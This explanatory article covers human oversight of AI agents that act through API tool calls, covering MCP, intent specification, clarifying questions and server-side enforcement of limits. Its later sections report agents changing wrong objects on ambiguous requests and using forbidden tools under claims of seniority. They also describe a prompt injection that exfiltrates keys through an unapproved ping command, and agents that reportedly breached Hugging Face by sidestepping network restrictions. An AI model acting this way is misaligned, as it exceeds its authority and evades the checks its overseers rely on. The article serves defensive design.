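# Human oversight of AI agents that act through APIs instead of screens

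## What does an agent that works through APIs do, and what does its user lose with the screen?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions in software, step by step. A chatbot can tell a traveller which flights leave on Wednesday, but an agent can also change the ticket. Human oversight of an agent means that a person directs it, watches it work, stops it and corrects what it did. Using a screen has long made much of this automatic, because anyone who wanted to change a ticket online had to look at the page where the change happened.

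Agents can now skip that page by using an API (application programming interface), a set of named operations that one program makes available to others, such as searching for fares or creating a calendar event. Companies have long connected their systems through APIs, with programmers writing each connection in advance. A language model can instead read the description of an operation, judge whether it fits the task and fill in the details. A tool call is one request by an agent to run a named operation with stated arguments (values such as a date or a booking number). An agent that works by tool calls can run headless, meaning without a graphical interface for a person, from start to finish. A screen agent works through the graphical interface, reading the screen and clicking and typing as a person would.

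An agent's API calls are harder for people to see than clicks, but easier for software to restrict, record and check.

### Inside a tool call

Many services connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets services describe their operations and agents call them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C, the plug that fits devices from many makers.

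Three programs take part in a call: the language model, the client (the application in which the model runs) and the server (the program that offers a service's operations). Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers these operations, describes the exchange. The client requests a list of tools, and for each one the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes and their types. The model picks a tool and supplies the arguments, the client sends the request, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses its next step. In the specification's example, the tool is `get_weather`, the only argument is "New York", and the result is a short text reporting 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The model only produces the request and ordinary software passes it on to the service, so the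 request can be checked before it is sent.

A server can also reject a request. In another example from the same document, the departure date is in the past, so the server returns an error flag with a sentence explaining that the date must be in the future. The model can then correct the date and try again.

Model Context Protocol describes tools as "model-controlled" and prescribes no particular user interface. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that the client show the user a call's arguments before sending them. Under the protocol, servers *must* validate inputs and control access, while clients *should* ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. In technical standards, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. A developer can therefore comply fully with the standard and still build an application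 in which nobody sees a call being sent.

### Rebooking a flight in six calls

Suppose an employee's meeting in Madrid moves from Tuesday to Wednesday. She asks her company's agent to rebook her flight, and the agent makes six API calls.

| Call | What passes between the programs | What she would see if she did it herself |
|---|---|---|
| Read the booking | A booking reference; the flights, price and fare conditions | Her trip, with both legs on one page |
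| Read the travel policy | Her place in the company; a price limit and a cabin class | The policy, including its exceptions |
| Search fares | A route and a date; a list of flights | All the flights side by side, including those she would reject |
| Hold a fare | The chosen flight; a reference and an expiry time | A seat and a price in a basket |
| Change the booking | The booking and hold references; a new ticket and a charge | Old and new flights, the extra cost and a button not yet pressed |
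| Email the traveller | An address and a text | The email, which reaches her either way |

Reading and searching change nothing at the airline. Holding a fare reserves a seat for a while, changing the booking spends the company's money, and sending the email gives the employee an account of what happened.

Without a screen, the user cannot even open her shopping basket. Model Context Protocol has no session that keeps track of earlier calls, so a server that keeps a basket returns an identifier, such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model repeats it in the next call. A held fare could work the same way. The seat would be in the airline's records, and the programs would exchange only a string of characters.

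### One meeting, by call and by click

*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that work through APIs with agents that work through a graphical user interface (GUI), using the example of scheduling a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar at 4 p.m. on March 8. An API agent with the right credentials can create the event in a single call. A GUI agent creates the same entry by opening the calendar in a browser, finding the day, filling in the fields and clicking to save.

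Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft rate API agents as more reliable than screen agents, because operations with fixed definitions behave predictably and developers can test them. Screen agents make mistakes when a layout shifts or a pop-up appears, and these mistakes accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, completes ten steps in a row only about 60% of the time. The researchers also rate API agents as more efficient, since one call can replace a string of menus, text fields and buttons. They argue that API agents are more secure as well, because a service can set access rules and usage limits for each operation, whereas an agent with free use of a graphical interface may click a control that deletes something.

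API agents are less transparent than screen agents. According to Zhang and colleagues, users of an API agent typically see the outcome without knowing which operations produced it, while a screen agent's clicks and keystrokes appear as they happen, so a person can follow them and step in.

Zhang and colleagues offer an analysis and did not test either kind of agent with people, so their claim that visible clicks help people catch mistakes is a reasonable guess. The claim also assumes that somebody is watching. A screen agent that clicks through a browser on a remote machine while its user is away is about as visible as an API call.

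The ratings will also go out of date at different speeds. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, report that the best agent in the original study of OSWorld, a test of 369 tasks in real desktop applications, completed fewer than 12.2% of them, against 72.4% for people. OpenAI later reported 38.1% for its own screen agent. Both figures are already out of date, which shows how quickly a reliability rating can change. Better models do not make tool calls more visible, because a tool call shows nothing on a screen.

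### What the screen did for control

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman, best known for his book *The Design of Everyday Things*, described two gaps between people and the machines they use, both of which good design narrows. The gulf of execution separates what a person wants from the action that will achieve it, so she has to work out which of the available controls to use. The gulf of evaluation separates what the machine did from her understanding of it, so she has to perceive what changed, interpret it and decide whether it is what she wanted.

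An airline's website narrows the gulf of execution by showing the options. The employee who wants to be in Madrid on Wednesday may not have considered flying on Tuesday evening until she sees that flight listed at half the price of the early one on Wednesday. The site also restricts what she can enter. It greys out past dates, fixes the passenger's name and has her choose airports from a menu. Each page shows the step she has reached, and she has several chances to notice a wrong month or a missing return leg. Before she pays, a page lists the old flights, the new ones and the difference in price. Nothing happens until she presses the button, which gives her a moment to stop. A confirmation page then shows the result, and she can return to it the next day.

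The screen was an imperfect means of control, but it showed the options, the steps and the result to the person affected by them without her having to ask. Designers decide what appears on a screen, and an airline may have its own reasons for displaying one fare in larger type than another. People also click through warnings they haven't read, a habit that becomes approval fatigue when an agent keeps asking for permission.

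An agent that works through APIs greatly narrows the gulf of execution, which is the gap between a user's goal and the actions needed to reach it. An employee can type one sentence instead of spending twenty minutes on a website. Designers call this intent-based interaction, because the user states the outcome and leaves the steps to the machine. The model now turns the request into actions, so an employee booking a trip never sees the Tuesday evening flight and never finds out that she would have preferred it. People discover some of their preferences only when they look at the choices, so they can't include those preferences in a request typed in advance.

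The gulf of evaluation gets wider. After the six calls, she has an email written by the agent. The facts about her ticket are in the airline's records, but she has to look them up, and the agent's fluent assurance that everything is in order gives her little reason to.

### The case for calls over clicks

In some ways, an agent is easier to oversee when it acts without a screen. Zhu and Cai regard APIs as the most legible way for an agent to act, because a typed call, one whose arguments must fit a declared form, names the operation and the values that go into it. The service can establish who is calling, check the values against the schema, record the request and return a structured answer. A click carries much less information, since its meaning depends on the window in front, the position of the page, the timing and perhaps a notification that popped up a moment earlier. Software that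 receives only "left click, 640 across, 412 down" cannot easily tell what state the application is in or what the agent intends, such as whether it is about to pay for something or close an advertisement.

In the rebooking example, the employer's software could read the price in the request to change the booking, compare it with the travel policy and block the request before it reaches the airline. To do the same for a screen agent, the software would have to interpret an image of the payment page.

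This is consistent with the low marks that Zhang and colleagues give API agents for transparency, because they consider what a user sees during the task, while Zhu and Cai consider what software can verify. A program on an employer's side can easily read a call that is opaque to the employee. Zhu and Cai did not test their claim that structured calls are easier to validate. It rests on how the two interfaces work, which supports it fairly well but gives weaker support to any claim that organisations do validate the calls.

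Zhu and Cai also describe the limits of the argument. A valid call can still be wrong. The server that rejects a departure in the past will accept a Wednesday flight that lands at noon for a meeting at ten, because the schema requires a date and a flight but contains no information about the meeting. Repeating a call can repeat its effect, so an agent that gets no response and tries again may pay twice. Calls that are each allowed can also have an impermissible combined result. For example, three changes to one trip might each stay under the price limit but together cost more than a new ticket. MCP does not solve these problems, and in Zhu and Cai's assessment it does not establish that a tool is safe, that a server deserves trust or that a completed call achieved what the user wanted.

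An API offers only the operations that its developers chose to publish, whereas a screen agent can reach nearly anything visible, so screen agents remain in use. Some agents combine both methods. Zhang and colleagues describe UFO, which prefers APIs and falls back on clicking where none exists. Zhu and Cai accept such a fallback provided that the same rules and records cover both routes. Otherwise, if the employer's check rejects an expensive fare, the agent could still buy it on the airline's website.

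Restricting input carries over to an API better than anything else the screen did for the employee, and it may even become stricter there. Somebody has to rebuild the display of options, the pause before payment and the view of the result.

### Services without a browser

The number of services that agents can use in this way grew noticeably in 2026. On 15 April Salesforce (2026), which sells software for keeping track of customers, announced Headless 360 with the words "No Browser Required". Salesforce promises agents access to the whole platform through APIs, a command line that takes typed commands, and MCP tools, more than 60 of them new. The product is called "headless" because, according to Salesforce's guide for administrators, the company has separated the business logic from the interface, so that one set of rules can serve any device or application.

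*Headless everything for personal AI* (Willison, 2026) collects predictions from the same month about why others would follow. The technologist Matt Webb expects headless services to spread because they are quicker and more dependable for personal agents than clicking around a graphical interface. Brandur Leach, who writes about APIs, thinks the availability of an API might decide which of several similar products customers choose. Neither these forecasts nor a vendor's launch shows how much work has moved to APIs.

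Screen agents navigate user interfaces to get work done, whatever their reliability. Salesforce's *Headless Toolkit*, the page that now describes the product under a new name, claims that AI agents cannot do this. The page's other claim is more useful for oversight. It says that every agent operates under its own auditable identity and inherits the permissions a company has already set. So far only the seller has described this feature, but if it works as described, an investigator could tell the agent's changes from the employee's.

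Headless services can still have screens. Salesforce keeps its browser interface for people who want it, and its April announcement also introduced a layer that draws small interactive components, such as flight status cards and rebooking workflows, inside chat programs and other applications. Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) describes a similar feature called MCP Apps, an extension that lets a service send an interactive page to the user's application. The service declares its templates beforehand so that the application can review them, and the user's actions on the page go through the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call.

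By September Salesforce was promoting interfaces again. *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026) reports the launch of AIforce, a "live interface layer" between company data and AI tools. ITPro's *Salesforce targets a sweet escape from the old school UI* (2026) traces AIforce to Headless 360 and leaves open how many companies are comfortable giving agents direct access to critical data.

A card listing three flights could thus appear between the search and the hold, letting the employee choose among them again. But the card appears only if somebody decided she should look at that point, whereas on the old website she had to look at the flights to book one.

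### Agents that nobody prompts

So far the employee has at least known that an agent was working, because she asked it to start. *Headless Agents* (Lhotka, 2026) describes agents that start without a request from anyone, triggered by an event such as a new row in a database, a file arriving in storage, a timer, or a message from another agent. Lhotka, a software developer, uses "headless" only for these agents, although an agent that a person prompts also runs headless if it works entirely through API calls. Both kinds consist of a language model with instructions and a program that carries out the calls.

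If a prompted agent produces nonsense, the person who asked will probably notice and can ask again. A triggered agent has no such person waiting for its result, and Lhotka warns that an error may stay hidden for days or weeks, until some consequence reveals it. He therefore wants a log of every run that records the triggering event, the tools called and the final output, along with alerts when a run fails. He also sees an advantage in triggered agents, because an agent with one narrow job is more predictable and easier to test than one that must handle whatever a person types. This is a practitioner's opinion without measurements behind it, and the advantage depends on how narrow the job is.

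A change in the employee's calendar could also set off the six calls without any request from her. The agent would then follow a standing instruction that someone in another department wrote months earlier, and would rebook the flight even if she meant to join the Wednesday meeting by video and cancel the trip. Because she didn't prompt the agent, she would first learn of the new flight from the email at the end.

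## How can a user say precisely what the agent should achieve?

The employee in the rebooking example might type, "My Madrid meeting has moved to Wednesday, please rebook my flight." If she were rebooking on the airline's website herself, she wouldn't need to start with a more precise goal, because she would have to settle the details along the way. She could not reach the payment page without choosing a date, a flight and a cabin, and deciding whether to change the return leg. To send someone the itinerary, she would have to type in an address.

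An API needs the same values, but now the model fills them in, and it can nearly always find plausible ones. If the user hasn't said whether she would rather fly on Tuesday evening or early on Wednesday, the call will still contain one of the two flights, and the server will accept either. Her request is underspecified, meaning it leaves open which operation to carry out, on which object, or how far to go.

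### Outcome, limits and permission

In *Intent by Discovery*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen calls telling a computer what result you want "intent-based outcome specification". He contrasts it with command-based interaction, such as clicking, in which the user gives one command, looks at the result and gives the next. Nielsen considers intent-based interaction the first new kind of user interface in 60 years, since commands replaced batch processing, in which people handed over a whole job at once and waited for the output. Users have to wait again when an agent runs for hours.

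According to Nielsen, a usable intent has at least three parts: the desired outcome, the constraints on how the system may reach it, and the limits of what the system may do by itself. A statement with all three is an intent specification. "Plan my Chicago trip" isn't one because it leaves out the budget, the meetings that can't move, and whether the system may buy tickets or only prepare options. The employee's sentence is also incomplete, because "rebook" suggests that the agent may spend money, but she hasn't said how much.

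Nielsen wants the agent to present a "run contract" before it starts a long task. The contract would include an estimated duration, a cost cap, a definition of "done" and a list of things the agent will not do, such as emailing people outside the company.

Many people would struggle to write such a document. Nielsen calls this the articulation barrier. Writing a description takes more effort than reading one, and he cites literacy research that classes about half the population of rich countries such as the United States and Germany as low-literacy users. A booking form only required the employee to recognise the right menu entry. Nielsen suggests giving people examples to choose from and keeping a record of their preferences that they can see and edit, so that the employee needn't explain every time that she won't fly before seven.

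### The gulf of envisioning

Some of the difficulty arises before the user types anything. In Norman's full seven-stage account of how people use machines, the second stage is forming an intention, which comes between having a goal and choosing an action. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that design research has mostly taken this stage for granted. It could do so because designers of ordinary software fit the available controls to what people are likely to want. A language model has no such controls, so the intention itself becomes the input.

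They call the resulting distance the gulf of envisioning. It separates a person's first idea of what she wants from a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it. They divide it into three gaps, and the employee could fall into each:

- **Capability.** She may not know what task to set, because she doesn't know whether the agent can see her calendar or move her hotel booking as well.
- **Instruction.** She may not know how to phrase the task. "As early as possible" could refer to the departure or the arrival.
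- **Intentionality.** She may not know what to expect back. She might be picturing a list of flights when the agent is about to buy a ticket.

Subramonyam and colleagues based this account on cognitive theory and an analysis of interfaces for generative tasks such as writing, so it explains the problem but does not measure how often it occurs with agents. Misunderstandings in those tasks are easy to correct, since someone who gets a dull wedding toast can ask for another. An agent that misunderstands a request to change a flight may incur a fee before the user can correct it.

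### The rebooking request as a typed object

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose turning a loose request into a structured document before the agent acts. The document has four parts, which they call contracts in the programmer's sense of stated conditions. These specify what the request means (semantic), what information the agent may rely on (evidentiary), how it may proceed (procedural), and what it has the authority to do (institutional). The document is "typed" because each field takes a declared kind of value, which ordinary software can check.

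Their own example is a request to rebook a trip because a vendor moved a meeting. Filled in for the employee, the object might look like this:

| Contract | Field and entry | What her sentence left open |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Traveller and trip: her staff number, one booking reference | Which trip, if she has two to Madrid this month |
| Meaning | Accept if: the flight lands before the meeting starts, in the same cabin unless someone approves another | By when she has to be in Madrid, and whether a cheaper cabin will do |
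| Meaning | Meeting time missing: ask | Whether the agent may assume nine o'clock |
| Evidence | Sources: current travel policy, current booking record, fares less than 15 minutes old | Whether last year's policy or this morning's price counts |
| Evidence | In a conflict: policy overrides preference | What to do if the flight she would like breaks the rules |
| Procedure | Steps: read the booking, check the policy, search, hold a fare if permitted | Whether the agent may give up the old ticket before it has found a new one |
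| Procedure | Rollback: release the held fare | What happens to the seat if she says no |
| Authority | Act alone if: domestic trip, same cabin, fare at most 200 higher | How much "rebook" allows the agent to commit |
| Authority | Refer to a person if: international trip, fare more than 200 higher, or a visa risk | When somebody else has to decide |

With these entries, the agent could hold a seat on its own if she flies from Barcelona but would have to consult someone if she flies from Lisbon. The authority fields bind the agent only if software outside the model enforces them.

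Armesto and Kolb keep the four contracts apart because each can fail while the others hold. An agent might find an excellent flight using an outdated policy, or choose the right ticket and buy it without permission. They define an action to include its text, who acts, on what, through which tool and when, so an agent may be allowed to draft an email but forbidden to send it.

The table helps because a missing answer shows up as an empty field. With the one-sentence version, the model would have settled the meeting time itself, and nobody would have known there was a question. The employee wouldn't have to fill in most of the table, because her employer could write the evidence, procedure and authority entries once for all trips. She would only need to confirm a booking reference and a time.

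Armesto and Kolb's proposal is conceptual, and they did not test it on a running system. Their central hypothesis is that when a request is still open, resolving what it means is a better use of effort than having the model search longer for a solution.

### Examples, tests and proofs

Programmers have the same problem, but they have more ways to state what they want in a form that can be checked. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) starts with a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4. Another might drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Both programs run without an error, but only one does what the person meant.

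Lahiri orders the remedies from partial statements of intent to complete ones. The least complete is a test, which pairs one input with the output it should produce. For the employee, a test could reject a flight that lands at noon when the meeting is at ten. Code contracts are next, and are general conditions that software checks each time it runs. They include postconditions, which for an agent must hold in the system state (here, the airline's own records) once the task is done. For example, the booking must show exactly one valid outbound ticket to Madrid.

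Logical contracts go further: they are written in a formal language so that a verification program can prove that they hold for every possible input. Domain-specific languages go furthest, with notations so complete that software can generate correct code directly from them. A travel request will rarely get beyond the first two levels. Even a proof that the booking software works correctly can't guarantee that the airline won't cancel the flight.

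Language models can help write these conditions. On Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from Java projects, postconditions written by language models caught one bug in eight. So a model can turn an ordinary description into a checkable condition, though most of the bugs went undetected.

Somebody then has to check the specification, and Lahiri regards this as the central bottleneck because only the user can say whether a specification is right. He suggests measuring whether it is sound, meaning that it accepts correct results, and complete, meaning that it rejects incorrect ones. In one example, expert reviewers had given a strong rating to a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty list would pass even when the two lists share elements. An automated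 check that tried out wrong answers exposed the gap.

The travel object has a similar gap. It accepts any flight in the same cabin that lands before the meeting starts. The employee's original flight was booked for a Tuesday meeting, so it also lands before the meeting on Wednesday. An agent could therefore leave her booking unchanged and correctly report that every criterion was met. A flight landing at 9:55 for a ten o'clock meeting would pass too. Software can find such cases by testing unusual outcomes against the criteria, but it can't tell whether arriving in Madrid a day early is a mistake or something the employee would welcome.

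TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, makes good use of this dependence on the user by generating several candidate programs, finding an input on which they disagree and asking the user whether a particular output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it, and they reported less mental effort. The study was small, it used benchmark problems, and developers are used to reading tests. Still, the method should suit travellers, since answering "Would you take a flight that lands at nine on Tuesday evening?" is much easier than writing down a rule about arrival times.

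### What agents do with a vague request

Experiments on ambiguous requests suggest that agents often guess. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built the AmPermBench test from four routine jobs in software maintenance: deleting old branches of code, cancelling jobs on a shared computer, restarting services and removing stored files. They wrote 32 requests for each job, 128 in all, varying three things. The instruction could be explicit ("cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a") or only a hint ("my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention"). The target could be one named job, a ticket, a range of tickets or just "the stale jobs", with no owner given. The work could take place in a development area or in one where mistakes affect other people. For every request, a fixed list specified which objects the agent was authorised to change and which it had to leave alone.

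Claude Sonnet 4.6, running without any permission checks, completed 29.7% of the 128 tasks safely. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an auto mode in which a second model screens risky commands. With that mode on, Sonnet completed 32.8% safely, a difference of four tasks. The screening helped with restarting services, where safe completions rose from 43.8% to 59.4%, but not with cancelling jobs or deleting branches. One likely reason is that the second model has to judge the command against the same vague request that misled the first.

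*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger test from the same research group, separates the kinds of vagueness. The researchers applied the 32 wordings to 69 tasks and ran all 2,208 requests on five combinations of model and agent program. The agents worked in isolated copies of the systems with confirmations switched off, and the researchers compared each system's state before and after. Depending on the combination, the agent changed the wrong object, went further than necessary, or both in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted.

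Unclear targets did by far the most damage. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were safe successes when the request named a unique object, but only 8.6% were when the reference fitted several objects. In 75.1% of those ambiguous runs, the agent changed a wrong object. Vague wording about what to do was less harmful, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. For an employee with two trips to Madrid, "Sort out XK4T9P" is therefore a safer instruction than "change my Madrid flight to Wednesday", because it identifies the booking, even though it leaves the action vague.

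How often an agent asked a clarifying question depended heavily on the model and also on the program that ran it. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked one in 44.5% of runs, while DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode did so in 1.7%. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's agent program but in only 10.5% in OpenCode. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's program gives the model an explicit way to ask the user questions.

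These rates come from a stress test that puts permitted and forbidden objects side by side. Several of the models were also small, and their makers have since replaced them, so the rates don't predict how often an agent will go wrong in an office. The pattern across wordings is better evidence because only the wording changed.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Intent Contracts* that when a request was ambiguous, agents still chose wrong targets even if they stated their intent before each step.

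A study of smart contracts suggests that getting more information from the user beforehand works better. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain and cannot change once they are running. In *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis*, Goel, Gliozzo and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe 600 existing contracts in about 140 words each, as a client might. Another model wrote a new contract from each description. The researchers then replayed the same transactions on both contracts and counted how often the new one behaved like the original.

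On 92 of the contracts, the code one model wrote from the short description matched the original on 55.6% of transactions. Answers to ten fixed questions raised this to 76.0%, and a complete requirements document of about 1,700 words raised it to 91.0%. The two other models tested gained 19 and 23 percentage points from the same answers. Checks and corrections after the code was written added at most about one point.

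The best three questions produced about 62% of the gain from asking all ten, and the best five produced about 74%. The useful questions concerned who may do what, when an operation should fail, what limits apply and whether anything is unusual. Questions about fees and time windows added nothing on average. One description never mentioned who could use the contract's functions, so the model followed convention and reserved some of them for an owner, and the contract matched only 25% of transactions. After the model received a single answer, that anyone could use the functions, the contract matched every transaction.

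The client in this study was a language model with access to the original contract, so it always had the answer. Goel and colleagues call the gains optimistic for that reason. A real client may have forgotten the answer or never thought about the question. Some of the answers also corrected errors in the descriptions. In a sample of 100 descriptions, 76 contradicted the contract they described, but the gain from the questions was just as large on the other 24.

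### When a question is worth asking

An agent that asked about every open field would be as tedious to use as the website it replaced. *Value of Information* (2026) applies a rule from decision theory to choose which questions an agent should ask. For each possible question, the agent estimates how good the outcome will be if it acts now and how good it will be, on average over the possible answers, if it asks first. The difference is the value of the information. The agent should ask the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and act once no question is worth the burden.

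Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the employee wants to keep her return flight on Thursday, and that correcting a wrong guess would cost €150. Acting now has an expected loss of 0.2 × €150, or €30. If asking her would settle the matter and the interruption is equivalent to losing €3, asking has a net value of €27. The agent should go ahead without asking if it is 99% sure, since the expected loss is then only €1.50, or if it is 80% sure but a correction costs €10, since the expected loss is then €2. Asking is less valuable if she replies in a hurry. If her answer still leaves a 10% chance of error, €15 of the expected loss remains and the net value of asking falls to €12.

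The rule favours questions that could change what the agent does over questions about whatever it is least sure of. The agent may have no idea whether the user prefers the aisle or the window, but if the wrong seat would bother her only a little, it should pick one without asking. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested a method that asks only when the answer should improve the result. On a household planning task, it satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking a fifth as many questions.

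The rule implies that agents should hesitate more when a mistake would do more damage, but agents left to their own judgment don't follow it very well. In the test with 69 tasks, they acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was contained and in 64.0% when it could spread to others. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often as they reasoned more. Agents also stop asking too early. In the smart-contract study, an agent that could decide when it knew enough asked 4.7 questions on average and ended up 5.4 points below the result with all ten questions.

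People don't always agree on when an agent needs to ask for clarification. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test with email, calendar and ticket tasks. The test's designers labelled 13 tasks ambiguous, but human annotators agreed that clarification was necessary on only 10 of them.

How much a question burdens a person depends on what else they are doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one human, where each question uses up attention that another task may need. An agent can first look for the missing fact itself, and it can do other work while it waits for a reply. Armesto and Kolb say that an agent should ask when the meaning of a request is unclear, but should look up a fact that is missing or out of date. The agent can probably find the time of the Madrid meeting in the employee's calendar, but not whether she is willing to travel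 the night before.

*DelegationBench* (2026) points out that asking for information also differs from asking for permission, because an agent can need permission even when it knows every fact.

### Wishes that form along the way

All of this assumes that the employee already knows what she wants. No field in the typed object would have captured her preference for the half-price flight on Tuesday evening, because she would form it only when she saw that flight listed. Subramonyam and colleagues describe the same thing in writing and other creative work, where people plan a little, do a little and revise their intentions as they go. Nielsen expects intent-based interaction to move towards exploration. In studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype for working with agents, users changed their criteria during a task.

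The objection is right about preferences, and it rules out any scheme that needs a complete specification at the start. It applies less to the rest of the specification. Before seeing any flights, the employee knows when her meeting begins, and her employer knows what it will pay and what the agent may buy. The specification also doesn't have to be complete until the agent does something that commits her, and the agent can search for flights and even hold a fare before then. It could therefore search from a rough request, show her three flights, and use her choice to complete the specification before it changes the ticket.

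What she discovers then depends on which flights the agent shows her. If the agent assumes she wants to fly on the day of the meeting and searches only Wednesday, she never sees the cheap Tuesday flight. At least one of the three flights should therefore fall outside the agent's first interpretation of her request and have a clear advantage, such as half the price.

When a calendar change triggers an agent to book a flight, no user is waiting to compare flights. The agent can search, hold the best match and send the user the options, but the hold expires. If she is on a plane or asleep until then, either the seat goes back on sale or the agent chooses for her using a rule that someone wrote months ago.

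## How are limits on the agent's actions set and enforced?

A rule limits an agent only if some program applies it to the agent's calls. On a website, the page itself often enforces the rules. Suppose a company's booking portal disables the "Confirm" button for expensive flights until the employee's manager ticks a box. If the company built that rule only into the page, an agent that calls the portal's API can book the flight without the manager's approval, because the server doesn't check for it.

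Security specialists have long recognised this as a design fault. *CWE-602*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers servers that rely on the client (the program at the user's end) to protect them. In one example, the client checks a user's password and only then sends the command `CHANGE-ADDRESS`. The server changes the address for whatever username it receives, without verifying that the check took place. Anyone who removes the password step from the client can therefore change another person's address.

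The entry is about attackers, but an agent can bypass a client-side check without ill intent, because it calls the operation directly and the code in the page never runs. In both cases, developers should repeat every client-side check on the server. The checks in the page still help honest users see immediately what is wrong with their input.

In *The Gatekeeper is leaving*, Stone, Pledger and Heiken (2026), who work at the consultancy PwC, argue that many companies' financial controls work only on the screen. One of their examples is the journal entry, which an accountant uses to record an amount moving from one account to another. The form on the screen may send each entry to a second person for approval. A program that posts the entry through the API can skip that step, and the company may notice only months later, when its accounts fail to reconcile. Similarly, a screen may hide a salary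 column from most staff, while an agent can read it in the underlying table.

Stone and colleagues say major audit firms have recently moved towards testing controls through the user interface, so auditors may miss an approval step that other routes bypass. They recommend posting an entry by every available route and checking that each one triggers the approval. PwC sells this kind of advice, and the article doesn't report how many companies have the problem, but any company can run the test on its own systems.

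### Whose authority the agent uses

Once the rules are on the server, or in a gateway between the agent and the service, software can check a call in three steps. For the call that changes the employee's booking, they are:

1. The software establishes who is calling and for whom. The client attaches a credential to the call, usually an access token, which is a string that the service issued earlier.
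2. It looks up what the credential permits. A token with permission to read bookings can't change one, however good the agent's reasons are.
3. It compares the arguments with the rules. The token may permit changes to bookings in general, but not a change that costs 900 dollars.

An agent's limits depend first on whose credential it uses. Many companies give a program a service account, a login that belongs to the software rather than a person. If the travel agent uses one account for the whole staff, it needs permission to change everybody's tickets, so it could mix up two names and rebook the finance director. Every change will also appear in the logs under "SYSTEM", as Stone and colleagues put it. They warn that service accounts, a known audit risk, could become the norm once agents do most of the work.

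With delegated authority, the credential names both the employee and the agent, and the agent can do no more than she could do herself. But her permissions are much wider than the task requires, since she can cancel any of her trips and read all of her email. A scoped credential narrows them to, for example, one booking for one afternoon. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions it needs. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a design that applies the principle within a single agent, giving one access token to the part that handles trusted input and a weaker one to the part that reads untrusted material such as web pages.

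An agent that starts when a calendar changes has no logged-in user whose authority it can use, so a company may be tempted to give it a service account. The company could instead ask the employee beforehand for a standing permission that covers only her own trips and expires after a set time.

### Why instructions to the model are not enough

The easiest place to put a limit is in the model's instructions, such as "never book business class". *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested how well models follow such instructions when someone tries to talk them out of it. In 48–68% of these scenarios, three models chose tools they had been told not to use. Claims of seniority, such as a user posing as the chief financial officer, worked best, succeeding up to 96% of the time. An explicit list of permitted tools reduced violations to 4–37%, depending on the model.

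Uppala then placed a proxy, an intermediary program, between the model and the MCP servers. The proxy removed forbidden tools from the servers' tool list before the list reached the model. Violations necessarily fell to zero because the model had no forbidden tools to choose.

The tool that makes an acceptable change to the employee's flight can also make an unacceptable one, so removing tools doesn't solve her problem. Researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities propose a more general approach in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). They treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A separate piece of software, called a reference monitor, permits or rejects actions according to a policy. It must check every action that matters, a requirement known as complete mediation.

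The paper describes what happens when a check is too coarse or misses one of the ways an agent can send data out. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran `ping`, which tests a network connection, without asking. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file that made the agent read secret keys and include them in the address it pinged, which sent the keys to the attacker's server. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads as part of its work.

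In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without direction from an outside attacker. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct network connections, but they could reach a shared service for downloading software packages and used it to send requests to the internet.

### One rule and three calls

The typed version of the employee's request already lets the agent act alone on a domestic flight in the same cabin for at most $200 more, and requires a person to decide on international or more expensive flights. This rule defines the agent's delegation envelope, the range of actions it may take without asking. Suppose the company adds a rule that the software must refuse any cabin change that nobody has approved in advance.

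| Flight in the proposed call | Domestic | Extra cost | Cabin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona to Madrid, economy | Yes | $140 | Same | Allowed: the software forwards the call to the airline |
| Barcelona to Madrid, business | Yes | $180 | Different | Refused: the agent gets an error that names the rule |
| Lisbon to Madrid, economy | No | $90 | Same | Sent to a person: the call waits for a decision |

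After the refusal, the agent can look for an economy seat and try again.

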